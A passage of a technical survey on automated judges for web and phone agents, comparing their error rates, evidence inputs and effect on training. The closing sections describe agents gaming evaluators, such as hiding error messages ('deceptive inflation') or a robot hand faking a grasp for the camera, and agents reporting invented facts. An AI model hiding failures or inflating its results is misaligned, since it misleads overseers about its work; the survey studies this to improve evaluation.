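*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the judge model by having several models apply the same rubrics to 140 other web runs. GPT-4o accepted 34% of the failed runs, GPT-5.1 accepted 12% and GPT-5.2 accepted none. But GPT-5.2 also rejected 28% of the successful runs, compared with 14% for GPT-4o. GPT-5.1 rejected no more successful runs than GPT-4o, so general strictness alone doesn't explain its improvement.

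### Taking away the last page

Lù and colleagues tested what the last page contributes by giving the simplified judge, running on GPT-4o mini, four versions of its input. All four included the agent's reasoning and actions.

| Final view | Precision | Recall | Successes accepted (of 295) | Failures accepted (of 811) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 73.9% | 218 | 141 (17%) |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 231 | 127 (16%) |
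| Accessibility tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 254 | 159 (20%) |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 241 | 147 (18%) |

With the screenshot, the judge accepted 13 more successes and 14 fewer failures, so 27 more of its 1,106 verdicts were correct. With the tree, it accepted 36 more successes and 18 more failures. The 36 are too many to be chance, but the changes in precision are small enough that they could be chance. The larger models' results don't confirm the screenshot's advantage in precision either. GPT-4o was more precise with the tree, and for Claude and Qwen the difference was less than one percentage point. All four models tested with both views had higher recall with the tree.

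The judge with both views made about ten more errors than the judge with only the screenshot. More evidence cannot lower the best accuracy a judge could reach, because the judge can ignore whatever doesn't help. If the difference is more than noise, it comes from how GPT-4o mini used its input.

The judge's answers about repetition show the same pattern. It found 59.1% of the repetitive runs with no final view, 46.4% with the tree, 18.5% with the screenshot and 16.8% with both. The last page should hardly matter here, because an agent that keeps clicking a disabled button leaves a visible pattern in its list of actions. With the screenshot, the judge reported repetition much less often, and its precision rose from 78.1% to 92.3%. In every version, only 6.5 to 7.2% of its reports of side effects were correct.

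### Why one page adds so little

Many of the failures are easy to recognize without seeing any page, because a judge can often tell from the actions alone that the agent never finished. Rosset and colleagues counted 707 runs in the full benchmark that ran out of steps before the agent stopped. The experts had marked 663 of those as failures, which is 70% of all failures.

The harder cases are the 595 runs that the agent ended itself, of which 52% succeeded. If the test set has the same mix, it contains about 240 failures of this kind. The judge without a final view accepted 141 failures in total. If nearly all of these were runs that the agent had ended, the judge accepted more than half of the failures that looked finished, well above its overall false positive rate of 17%.

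In other runs, the decisive fact was on an earlier page. When the agent wrongly described a product as the one in the second row and second column, a screenshot of the opened product would not show where it had been in the grid. The Google Pixel task asks the agent to find the latest listing of a white Pixel and post a comment offering $10 less than the asking price. The last page can show the phone, the price and the comment, but not whether a newer listing existed. *An Illusion of Progress?* also found that a judge with only the last screenshot agreed with humans less often as runs got longer.

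Better evidence would not have prevented every error. In the cereal example, the list of actions already showed that the agent had bought nothing. Pan and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts from each of their judges and attributed about half of the GPT-4 and GPT-4V judges' errors to faulty reasoning. Misread screenshots accounted for about 5% of GPT-4V's errors, and ambiguous tasks for about 30%. However, they had no category for evidence that appeared only on an earlier screen, so some of the errors they attributed to reasoning may have come from missing evidence.

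GPT-4o mini may also have been too weak to make much use of a screenshot. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) used judges based on Codex and Claude to look for successful runs that official checkers had wrongly failed. The Codex judge found 14 with screenshots and 8 without, and the Claude judge found 10 with them and 6 without. The experiment removed every screenshot, so it doesn't show how much the final one alone would help a newer model.

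### Official checkers miss successes

The benchmarks' official checkers make the opposite error and reject many successes. On the test set, they accepted only 165 of the 295 successes, a recall of 55.9%. They accepted just 32 of the 811 failures, so their precision was 83.8%. Their rules contain a privileged reference, the expected result, but often define it too narrowly.

For instance, a user asks which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the name "Acadia National Park", so it fails an agent that gives the name in a full sentence, even though any judge that understands the sentence would pass the answer.

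Looser rules can instead accept answers that should fail. *Surfer 2* (2025) reports that 45 WebArena tasks require an exact match and 176 only require the answer to include certain text. Under an inclusion rule, an agent could name five parks and pass as long as Acadia was one of them.

In AgentRewardBench, experts judged about 24% of the checker's failure verdicts on WebArena to be wrong (55 of 229). *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found a similar share, 5 of 23, in a separate audit. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes a later release, WebArena-Verified, with audited tasks and reference answers, so these error rates may not apply to that release.

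False rejections don't affect all agents equally. On VisualWebArena, the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 35.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 28.3%. The official checker gave them 17.4% and 23.9%, which reverses their order. With 92 runs per agent, neither gap is strong evidence of which agent is better, but the experts and the checker graded the same runs, so the reversal comes from the grading. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) shows that a language-model judge can also reverse the order of two agents if its error rates differ between them.

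The harm from a missed success, where a judge marks a successful run as a failure, depends on how the verdict is used. Lù and colleagues rank judges by precision because marking failed runs as successes puts them into training data. Pan and colleagues found that missed successes are the more harmful error when agents retry after a reported failure, because an agent that repeats a task it has already completed nearly always fails.

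### How reliable are the expert labels?

All of these figures depend on the experts' labels being correct. Rosset and colleagues had an expert recheck 30 runs labeled successful in which the agent had finished within its step limit. The expert judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the task was to open the item whose image was a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. The original annotators could see that image, so missing evidence does not explain their label.

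In this report's terms, the success labels have a precision of about 73%, which Rosset and colleagues describe as a false positive rate of 0.27. With only 30 runs, the true share of disputed successes could plausibly be from 14% to 44%.

Some of the eight labels may not be mistakes. Rosset and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent does something lasting that the user didn't ask for, such as adding a warranty to a purchase, while Lù and colleagues record side effects separately from success. The original annotators could also have disputed many successes despite agreeing 89.3% of the time. If the first annotator had marked every disputed run a success, the second would have rejected about a quarter of the first one's successes.

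People miss failures in runs that look competent. In another experiment by Rosset and colleagues, annotators graded web runs, then read an AI verifier's reasoning and changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure. One annotator had accepted a search for the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 because the agent had set the right filters, but the results showed a cheaper car. Some annotators may have deferred to the verifier, but in this case the screenshot supported the verifier's judgment.

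If the recheck is right, correcting the disputed labels would lower the judges' already low precision, because some runs counted as correct acceptances were actually failures. Suppose 27% of the labeled successes are failures, the judges accept these as often as the other labeled successes, and the failure labels are all correct. GPT-4o's best precision then falls from 69.8% to about 51%. Label corrections could raise precision only if the experts had marked some successes as failures, and Rosset and colleagues did not recheck any failures.

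Recall changes in the other direction. Under the same assumptions, a perfect judge would reject 27% of the labeled successes, so its recall against the published labels would be only 73%. Some of the labeled successes that o4-mini rejected may therefore have been failures.

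## Screenshots from the whole run: judging agents on live websites

On WebArena's self-hosted sites, a checker can query the data behind the pages. People testing an agent on Amazon or Google Flights don't have that access, and prices and listings there change from day to day. *WebVoyager* (2024), an early benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 live sites, has a complete and reasonably stable list of correct answers for only 22.3% of its tasks. Sun and colleagues' verifier can inspect a test machine after a run, but on a live website a judge has only the recorded screenshots, the agent's actions and reasoning, and its final answer.

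Three judges for such runs use different parts of the recording. The first comes with the WebVoyager benchmark. *An Illusion of Progress?* introduced the second, WebJudge, together with Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. Rosset and colleagues built the third, the Universal Verifier, at Microsoft.

| Judge | Screenshots | Actions | Final answer | Usual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
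| WebVoyager's judge | All, or the last 30 if there are more | No | Yes | GPT-4V, later GPT-4o |
| WebJudge | Those it rates relevant to the task | Yes | No | o4-mini |
| Universal Verifier | The most relevant ones for each criterion | Yes | Yes | GPT-5.2 |

### How many screenshots a judge needs

*WebVoyager* compared GPT-4V's verdicts with human labels on 300 runs while varying the number of screenshots. Agreement was 75.3% with only the last screenshot, 79.7% with the last two, 81.3% with the last three and 85.3% with all of them. Kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.70. The effect was much larger than in AgentRewardBench, where adding the final screenshot to the agent's reasoning and actions corrected a net 27 of 1,106 verdicts.

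Those runs had at most 15 steps. Operator, a web agent that OpenAI released in early 2025, often produced more than 100 screenshots per run in the tests for *An Illusion of Progress?*. On Operator's longer runs, WebVoyager's judge agreed with humans much less often, as did the judge given only the last screenshot. WebVoyager's judge probably missed what mattered among so many images.

Most steps in a recording aren't needed to check the agent's answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) marked the steps in 96 web runs that a person would need to see to do this, such as a search query, a filter setting or a page with the relevant price. Runs averaged 12.3 steps, of which 3.1 (25%) contained such evidence. The others were mostly page loads, scrolling, dead ends and failed clicks. Two annotators labeled every step independently, with a kappa of 0.80. The sample excluded runs without an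 answer and tasks without a single verifiable answer, so the share could be different for messier runs.

WebJudge is meant to pick out the useful steps in a run. A model first lists the requirements stated in the task, such as a location and a minimum rating. It then describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps it if it scores at least 3. WebJudge bases its final verdict on the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions. Its agreement with humans stayed fairly high even on Operator runs of 80 steps.

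Selection can also discard evidence. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that uses a language model to pick out evidence pages for a user, and it found 86.3% of the pages the annotators marked. A judge with a similar miss rate would lose about one relevant page in seven.

### Showing the judge the agent's own account

WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer and its reasoning. One motive was practical, since Operator doesn't reveal its intermediate thoughts and another agent, SeeAct, returns no final answer. The other was that agents' answers often contain false statements, which *An Illusion of Progress?* identifies as a main cause of false credit by WebVoyager's judge. It compared four judges, all running on GPT-4o, with human labels on Online-Mind2Web:

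| Judge | Agent's own account | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrek's judge | Reasoning | 66.9% |
| WebVoyager's judge | Final answer | 73.9% |
| Pan and colleagues' judge | Neither | 79.4% |
| WebJudge | Neither | 83.6% |

AgentTrek's judge was originally a filter for training data, and its figure covers only three agents. Those agents failed about 70% of their tasks, so a judge that rejected every run would have agreed with the human labels more often than AgentTrek's judge did.

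In one example, a user asked for Nissan and Honda cars near Kentwood, Michigan. The agent's answer began "Here are some Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood" but listed a car in Murrieta, California. A judge that accepts this answer had enough evidence to reject it, because the answer gives the car's location. In another example, the agent presented a job as the most recent one without having sorted the listings by date. The judge has to look at the page or the agent's actions to notice this problem.

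The comparison doesn't show how much harm the agent's account does by itself, because the four judges also differ in their prompts and in how they handle screenshots. WebVoyager's prompt is unusually lenient. Screenshots prevail when they contradict the answer, but the judge is told to "choose to believe the content" when the answer includes something no screenshot shows. An invented price therefore passes if the real price never appeared in a screenshot.

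The labels may also favor WebJudge because the annotators worked from the task, the actions and the screenshots, the same evidence WebJudge uses. If an agent opened the right page but misreported its contents, the annotators could reasonably have marked the run as a success, and a judge that read the answer and rejected it would have counted as wrong.

Other results suggest that a judge can still perform well when it sees the agent's text. WebJudge with o4-mini reached 82.0% precision on AgentRewardBench, and its input there included the agent's reasoning with each action. In *BrowserArena* (2025), GPT-4o chose the better of two agents on 25 tasks. It agreed with human choices 79% of the time with only the text record, 68% with both the text and animations of the screen, and 48% with only the animations. On so few tasks, the gap between 79% and 68% is about three verdicts.

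The OSU NLP Group, which runs the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard, still tells developers to submit only factual actions, such as clicks and typed text, because the agent's own statements lead to many false positives. Omitting those statements matters little when the task is to open a page or apply a filter, but when the user wants information, the judge has to evaluate the agent's answer. Rosset and colleagues describe a run in which the agent found the Brooklyn neighborhood maps on the website of New York's transit authority and noted their names, but never gave the user the list. Without the final answer, a judge could hardly distinguish this run from one in which the user received the list.

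### How the Universal Verifier works

The Universal Verifier first writes a rubric from the task alone, then checks the agent's final answer against the screenshots. In an earlier version, a single model call both wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met.

Models also invent requirements. One task asked for a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and for songs by its performers on Spotify. An early rubric took off points because the agent hadn't supplied ticket information, an event link or Spotify links, none of which the user had requested. The run scored 5 out of 9 and failed, but under the revised rubric it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. Rosset and colleagues estimate that about half of the verifier's total gain in kappa came from better rubrics, which improved the definition of success without adding evidence about the run.

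Some criteria are conditional. If a user asks what a window seat costs on a direct flight, the price criterion does not apply when the screenshots show that no direct flight exists.

Next, a model rates every screenshot's relevance to each criterion, and the verifier keeps the top few per criterion. In a task to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon, one screenshot scored 10 for identifying the product and 0 for finding it on Amazon. The last screenshot scored 10 for the purchase. Because each criterion has its own ranking, the verifier keeps the magazine page however many Amazon pages score well on the other criteria. The procedure takes many model calls, about 65 for a run of 47 screenshots and three criteria.

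The verifier then scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's text and actions alone and then with the selected screenshots. A model that sees the screenshots from the start may use them to fill gaps in the agent's account and miss that the agent had no basis for a claim. Where the two scores differ, the verifier looks more closely, and the screenshots override what the agent wrote.

One task asked for notable performance comparisons of an image-captioning model. The agent opened the abstract of the relevant paper, which reports an improvement of 2.8% on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality, but answered that the improvement was 6.2%. A judge reading only the text would have no reason to suspect the answer, because the agent consulted the right paper and reported a specific number. The screenshot of the abstract shows the error. WebVoyager's judge would also receive that screenshot, and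 its prompt would give it priority, but the judge would have to find the one number that contradicts the answer among all the images of the run.

The rules for claims that no screenshot supports are the reverse of WebVoyager's. A run fails if the agent states a price that appears nowhere in the recording. It also fails if the agent didn't check everything it needed to. One agent named the top hockey team in the NHL's Western Conference after checking only one of the conference's two divisions, and its run failed even though the team might have been right. But an agent may report that a business has no online booking if none of the pages shows a booking option.

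Another pass checks for side effects, since no rubric can cover everything an agent might do. In one run, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent put the sensor in the cart.

The verifier returns two results. The process score is

(points earned) / (points available),

summed over the criteria that apply, and it doesn't penalize obstacles outside the agent's control. The outcome verdict is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that a login wall stops before it can add the right product to the cart can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome.

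### Results on two sets of labeled runs

Rosset and colleagues compared the three judges on runs by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. Microsoft's own experts labeled 140 runs, which make up the internal set. Annotators hired through Browserbase labeled the other 106, which came from Online-Mind2Web. Microsoft was testing its own system, and one of the paper's five authors works at Browserbase. The table gives error rates for outcome verdicts.

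| Judge | Internal: failures accepted | Internal: successes rejected | Browserbase: failures accepted | Browserbase: successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

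The published rates imply that the internal set contains 81 successes and 59 failures. WebVoyager's judge made about 46 errors with GPT-4o and 42 with GPT-5.2. The total changed little mostly because the newer model accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. WebJudge's errors rose from about 40 to 50 with GPT-5.2. The Universal Verifier made about 27 errors, nearly all of them rejected successes. It rejected about as many successes as WebJudge did with o4-mini but accepted only about 1 failure, compared with WebJudge's 13, a difference that greater strictness alone would not produce.

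Rosset and colleagues attribute the verifier's advantage to its design, not its model. Another of their tests on the internal set partly supports this. Running entirely on GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier accepted 36% of the failures and rejected 12% of the successes. Both rates were lower than those of WebVoyager's judge with the same model. The verifier's kappa was 0.53, compared with 0.31 for WebVoyager's judge, and switching that judge to GPT-5.2 raised its kappa only to 0.43. But the model affected false credit more than the design did. GPT-5.2 accepted almost no failures, as in the test with fixed rubrics on the same runs.

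None of these tests separates the effect of a judge's evidence from the effect of its instructions. The Universal Verifier receives actions that WebVoyager's judge does not, but it also has a rubric and stricter rules on unsupported claims.

The internal results probably overstate how well the verifier performs, because its designer developed it on the same 140 runs. The designer revised the system over three weeks and 32 experiments, checking each version's agreement with the labels on those runs. The other two judges had no such tuning.

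On the Browserbase runs, the verifier accepted just 8% of the failures, but its precision was only a little over 60% because few runs succeeded. The published rates imply about 17 successes among the 106 runs. The verifier accepted about 12 of these and about 7 of the 89 failures. The same calculation gives a precision of 29% for WebJudge with o4-mini. These figures are rough because there were so few successes.

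With o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with humans on 85.7% of runs in its original paper, *An Illusion of Progress?*, but on only 64% of the Browserbase runs. The tasks come from the same benchmark, but the agent and the labels were different. Fara-7B's answers often contain false claims, and the Browserbase annotators could take those into account.

### One agent, two success rates

The choice of judge can greatly change an agent's reported performance. Rosset and colleagues graded Fara-7B's runs on 594 WebVoyager tasks with both judges. The agent's success rate was 74.6% with WebVoyager's own judge and 37.9% with the Universal Verifier. For an agent based on GPT-5, the rates were 90.6% and 71.0%.

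The true rate for Fara-7B may well lie between the two, since the Universal Verifier rejects many successes. If s is the true success rate, a judge accepts a share

s × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − s) × false positive rate

of all runs. Solving for s with the verifier's error rates gives 55% if they are the ones from the internal set and 49% if they are the ones from the Browserbase set. This is only a rough guide, because a judge's error rates depend on the agent and the tasks. The same correction puts the GPT-5 agent above 100%, which means that the verifier must reject far fewer than a third of that agent's successes.

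Human review doesn't necessarily fix an inflated score. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) points out that some developers, including those of the agent Browser Use, combine automatic grading with a human check that skips runs already marked as successes. Such a check can correct runs wrongly marked as failures but not those wrongly marked as successes, so it can only raise the score.

### What the annotators changed their minds about

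The Browserbase annotators revised some of their judgments after reading the reasons given by an AI verifier, the Universal Verifier, as in the Porsche search. They changed 34 of their outcome judgments (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure.

The effect on the labels was larger than that percentage suggests. The published rates imply that the annotators, by majority vote, counted about 30 successes before reading the verifier's reasons and about 17 afterward, a drop of more than 40%.

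Some of the original mistakes came from overlooking evidence. One annotator first gave credit for the Brooklyn maps even though the final answer visibly contained no list. In another run, the agent named UPS locations and the services they offered. The same annotator accepted the services because they sounded normal for UPS, then went back to the screenshots and found that none showed them. The annotator had used background knowledge where evidence was missing, much as WebVoyager's judge is prompted to do.

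The annotators could also have made some of the changes out of deference to the verifier, since 33 of the 34 moved toward its verdict. But they did not always defer. After reading the verifier's reasons, they still accepted about 6 of the roughly 19 runs that they had first accepted and it had rejected. The study did not show them deliberately wrong verdicts, which would have tested how easily a plausible explanation persuades them.

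The Browserbase error rates reported above use labels the annotators gave after reading the verifier's reasons. Measured against their independent labels, the verifier rejected 62% of the successes instead of about a third, and its kappa was 0.39. This weakens the claim that the verifier agrees with humans as well as humans agree with each other. Two annotators working independently had a kappa of 0.57, and the verifier matched that, with 0.58, only on labels that its reasons had influenced.

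Both sets of labels come from people looking at a recording. If a site displayed a confirmation page but never stored the order, the annotators and the judge would make the same mistake, and the agreement figures would not reveal it. *Fara-1.5* (2026), on training Fara-7B's successor, uses the Universal Verifier's process score to select training runs on live websites. Its developers prefer to have a model compare the database before and after the run when they can recreate the task on a synthetic site, partly because this produces fewer wrong verdicts.

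## Phone agents trained on a judge's verdicts

Wang and colleagues tested judges on phone agents' runs, then trained an agent on some of the judges' verdicts. Their benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, compares the judges' verdicts with human labels.

### Runs and judges

MobileJudgeBench contains 931 runs on 289 tasks in 68 Android apps, drawn from six older benchmarks. The agents were GPT-5-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, UI-TARS-72B and Llama 3.3 70B. Two to four graduate students labeled each run from its screenshots, actions and agent reasoning. Pairs of annotators agreed on 88.4% of the success labels and settled their disagreements by discussion. They counted 492 runs as successes and 439 as failures.

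The benchmark tests six judging methods, five of them adapted from earlier work. Each ran on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GLM-4.6V and Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

| Method | What the judge sees |
|---|---|
| A3, final state | The last screenshot and its interface tree (an accessibility tree) |
| A3, essential states | Screenshots from the whole run, checked against sub-goals that a model lists first |
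| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with marks where the agent tapped or scrolled |
| AndroidArena | The actions and screen elements at each step, as text |
| AgentRewardBench | The last screenshot, a list of its elements and a summary of the steps |
| Simple baseline | All actions and up to 48 screenshots |

### The last screen against the whole sequence

Only A3's final-state method has no record of the earlier steps. The next table compares it with the simple baseline. In each cell, the first figure is for the last screen and the second is for the sequence. The figures in the last column follow from the published scores.

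| Judge model | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.4% / 90.8% | 61.9% / 95.1% | 7% / 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.8% / 90.9% | 84.7% / 96.3% | 17% / 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.4% / 86.0% | 68.7% / 86.0% | 11% / 14% |
| GLM-4.6V | 78.1% / 84.9% | 70.5% / 93.3% | 14% / 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 81.5% / 85.7% | 82.9% / 92.5% | 20% / 22% |

The sequence judge was more accurate than the last-screen judge with every model, mainly because it recognized more successes. With GPT-5-mini, it accepted about 468 of the 492 successes, compared with 305 for the last-screen judge. But it also accepted about 62 failures, compared with 32, and it gave more false credit with four of the five models. A judge that sees only the last screen often can't confirm that the agent did anything, so it rejects good and bad runs alike.

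The two methods also have different instructions. The baseline's prompt includes a note that a task may be complete before the last step and a warning against being too strict. Such differences seem to matter, because A3's other method is given screenshots from the whole run and does little better than the final-state method. Its accuracy is 78.1% with GPT-5-mini and 83.7% with Gemini, and with Qwen it is slightly worse than the final-state method. The AgentRewardBench judge, which is given the last screen and a summary of the steps, was the most accurate method with Claude (87.2%) and GLM (86.1%). So a judge needs some record of the earlier steps, though not necessarily screenshots.

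The baseline's precision is 81 to 88%, compared with below 70% for web judges in AgentRewardBench. Most of that gap comes from different success rates. More than half of the phone runs succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the web runs, so a judge with the same false positive rate would wrongly accept fewer phone runs.

### Screenshots, resolution and the agent's reasoning

Wang and colleagues varied the baseline's inputs to find out which ones matter. The inputs in each of the first four rows below total roughly the same number of pixels.

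| Input, in addition to the actions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 screenshots, full resolution | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| 16 screenshots, 1/4 of the pixels each | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| 48 screenshots, 1/16 of the pixels each | 90.6% | 85.6% |
| 192 screenshots, 1/64 of the pixels each | 86.6% | 82.3% |
| 3 full screenshots and interface trees | 86.7% | 84.1% |
| 3 full screenshots and agent reasoning | 88.8% | 83.8% |
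| 3 full screenshots, trees and reasoning | 89.9% | 84.1% |

Going from 3 screenshots to 16 improved accuracy even though each image was less sharp. Accuracy dropped between 48 and 192, probably because the judge could no longer read the screens and so lacked evidence, rather than because it had too many images. Only 12 of the 931 runs have more than 48 screens, so for nearly all runs the judge received the same screens in both conditions, with a quarter as many pixels each in the second.

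Interface trees alone made almost no difference to accuracy. Including the agent's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 1.7 points and didn't change Qwen's, so it did no visible harm here.

The choice of screenshots also made little difference. Limited to eight, the judge was 89.6% accurate with evenly spaced screenshots and 89.3% with screenshots chosen around informative actions, such as typing or switching apps.

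### What the judges got wrong

Wang and colleagues collected the runs that at least four of five methods misjudged, not counting their own baseline. There were 48 such runs with GPT-5-mini as the judge and 78 with Qwen, and 22 runs appeared in both sets. The team sorted the errors into seven types. Whether each type comes from missing or misread evidence depends on what the judges received.

| Error | Example | Source of the error | GPT-5-mini | Qwen |
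|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-frame anchoring | The agent creates the requested folder, then opens another screen. Judges reject the run. | Misread, if the judge saw the earlier steps | 12 | 1 |
| Invisible state change | The agent adds songs to a queue from a menu but never opens the queue. Judges reject the run. | Missing | 7 | 1 |
| Verification gap | The agent makes an account private, but no screenshot confirms it. Judges reject the run. | Missing | 2 | 1 |
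| Unfamiliar success state | The task is to start chatting, and the benchmark only requires opening a new conversation. Judges expect a sent message. | Missing: the benchmark's definition of success | 9 | 4 |
| Surface match | A page lists the right flights, but the agent never identifies the cheapest. Judges accept the run. | Misread | 8 | 17 |
| Partial completion | The requested text is in the editor, but the agent never saves the note. Judges accept the run. | Mostly misread | 5 | 27 |
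| Violated constraint | The agent opens a parking lot, but not the nearest. Judges accept the run. | Misread, if the distances were visible | 5 | 27 |

A judge that sees only the last screen cannot avoid last-frame anchoring, but in each of these cases at least two judges had the earlier steps in their input and still relied on the last one. A run entered the set only if at least four of the five methods failed on it, and only two of the five lack a step-by-step view of the screens.

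The unsaved note is harder to classify. A careful judge could have noticed that the editor showed an unsaved draft, but only checking the phone's storage would confirm that the file did not exist.

Most of GPT-5-mini's shared errors were rejected successes (30 of 48), while most of Qwen's were accepted failures (71 of 78). GPT-5-mini's caution varied with the method, though. It rejected 25 to 38% of the successes with the AgentRewardBench and A3 methods, but only about 5% with SPA-Bench's method and the baseline, where accepted failures were the more common error. Qwen's accepted failures outnumbered its rejected successes with all six methods, so its leniency looks more like a property of the model.

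A judge whose success verdicts are usually correct can still rank agents poorly. Across the 30 combinations of method and model, a judge's accuracy correlated strongly with how well its ranking matched the human one (a rank correlation of 0.89), while the precision of its success verdicts had no correlation with it (0.00). Claude with AndroidArena's method had a precision of 91.1% but produced the worst ranking because it missed a third of the successes. Each of the 24 "agents" in these rankings is one model on one benchmark, so the rankings partly reflect which benchmarks are easy.

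### One agent, four sources of reward

Wang and colleagues trained UI-TARS-7B-SFT, a small phone agent, on the easy tasks of the AndroidWorld benchmark. They trained a separate copy with each of four reward sources and kept all other settings the same. One source was AndroidWorld's official checker, which inspects the state of the phone. The other three were the simple baseline judge running on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

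The agent attempts each task eight times, and the judge gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Suppose all eight attempts fail but the judge accepts one. The average reward is 1/8, so the accepted attempt is 7/8 above it and the others are 1/8 below, and the agent learns to repeat a failure. If the judge had correctly rejected all eight, the rewards would have been equal and the agent would have learned nothing. So on tasks the agent can't yet do, it learns only when the judge wrongly accepts an attempt.

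The official checker scored all the trained agents, regardless of where their training rewards came from. The table's second column shows each reward source's agreement with the human labels on MobileJudgeBench's AndroidWorld runs.

| Source of reward | Agreement with humans | Best success rate, easy tasks | Best success rate, all tasks | Success rate after training, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
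| Official checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

Agents trained on more accurate rewards performed better, but the lead of the agent trained on the checker is probably overstated. That agent can learn the checker's particular rules, including any that are wrong, and its score then depends on the same rules. Wang and colleagues treat this result as an upper bound.

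The experiment also doesn't show what effect better evidence would have. All three judges received the same kind of input, up to 48 screenshots and the actions, so they differed only in the model. The checker uses different evidence, but it also differs from the judges in being a program with the expected result built in.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate judges but tended to make opposite errors, so comparing the agents trained on their verdicts offers a test of which error does more damage. The published percentages imply that each judge made 23 errors on 205 runs. GPT-5.2 accepted 4 failures and rejected 19 successes, while Qwen accepted 18 failures and rejected 5 successes. GPT-5.2 produced the better agent when each agent's best checkpoint (a version saved during training) is compared. But its lead on the easy tasks was only 5 of 183 test attempts, and the two agents tied on the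 full set of tasks at the end of training. The reported computing time also implies only one training run per source of reward, and a second run could easily change the order.

A second study, *GSAR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), did vary the evidence. It gave a judge the current screen and the agent's past actions, with or without a privileged reference, which was a screenshot of the finished task with the relevant elements marked. On more than 300 recorded AndroidWorld runs, the reference raised the accuracy of one judge model, Qwen3-VL-32B, from 76.8% to 92.1%. Without it, the judge often accepted failures, its rewards during training were too high, and the resulting agents were weaker. Since the judge model was the same with and without the reference, this is better evidence that what a judge sees affects what an agent learns.

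Even with the reference, training with the judge improved the agent less than training with fixed rules. In a separate test on AndroidWorld, the agent's success rate was 26.7% before training, 30.2% after training with the judge and 32.8% after training with the official checker. The reference also shows only one acceptable final screen.

### Why training makes false credit worse

An error rate measured on recorded runs applies to a fixed set of runs, but an agent trained on the judge's verdicts can change which runs it produces, and training rewards it for those the judge overrates. In an early example from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a robot hand moved between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

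Lang and colleagues derive this incentive from a model in which human evaluators see less of the environment than the agent does. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened and rates the run by its expected value under that belief. This rating is the run's apparent value, G_obs, which can differ from its true value, G. A standard learning method treats the ratings as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it optimizes average apparent value, J_obs, instead of average true value, J.

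In their example of hidden error messages, the agent installs a graphics driver, which always works, and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. Installing the driver earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns 10. A failed CUDA installation loses 5 points, and hiding the error message loses 1 more. The total is 11 if both installations work, −4 if CUDA fails with the error visible, and −5 if it fails with the error hidden.

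If the log mentions only the driver, the agent either stopped there, which is worth 1, or hid a failure, which is worth −5. If the evaluator considers both equally likely, the run appears to be worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2, which is better than the −4 for an open failure.

| Behavior | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA and show any error | (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 | 3.5 |
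| Install CUDA and hide any error | (11 − 5)/2 = 3.0 | (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5 |

Training on the evaluator's ratings therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, although showing them is better. A more suspicious evaluator would help only if they put the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6 whenever the log is silent. Below that threshold, they would rate a silent log higher than one that shows a failure.

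Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the agent makes its results look better than they are. The opposite problem is overjustification, in which the agent spends effort on looking good. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can turn on a long log that the user would prefer not to see. If the evaluator assumes that an installation with a silent log has only a 10% chance of having succeeded, the quiet installation is worth 3.0 but appears to be worth 0.75. With the long log, the true and apparent values are both 2.5, so the agent learns to produce the long log and loses 0.5 of real value.

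They prove that at least one of these problems must occur when the behavior that looks best is not truly the best and the truly best behavior does not look best. The proof assumes that each state always produces the same observation. For any behavior,

J_obs − J = (average overestimation) − (average underestimation).

The behavior that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so the left side is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, so the evaluator either overestimates this behavior more (deceptive inflation) or underestimates it less (overjustification).

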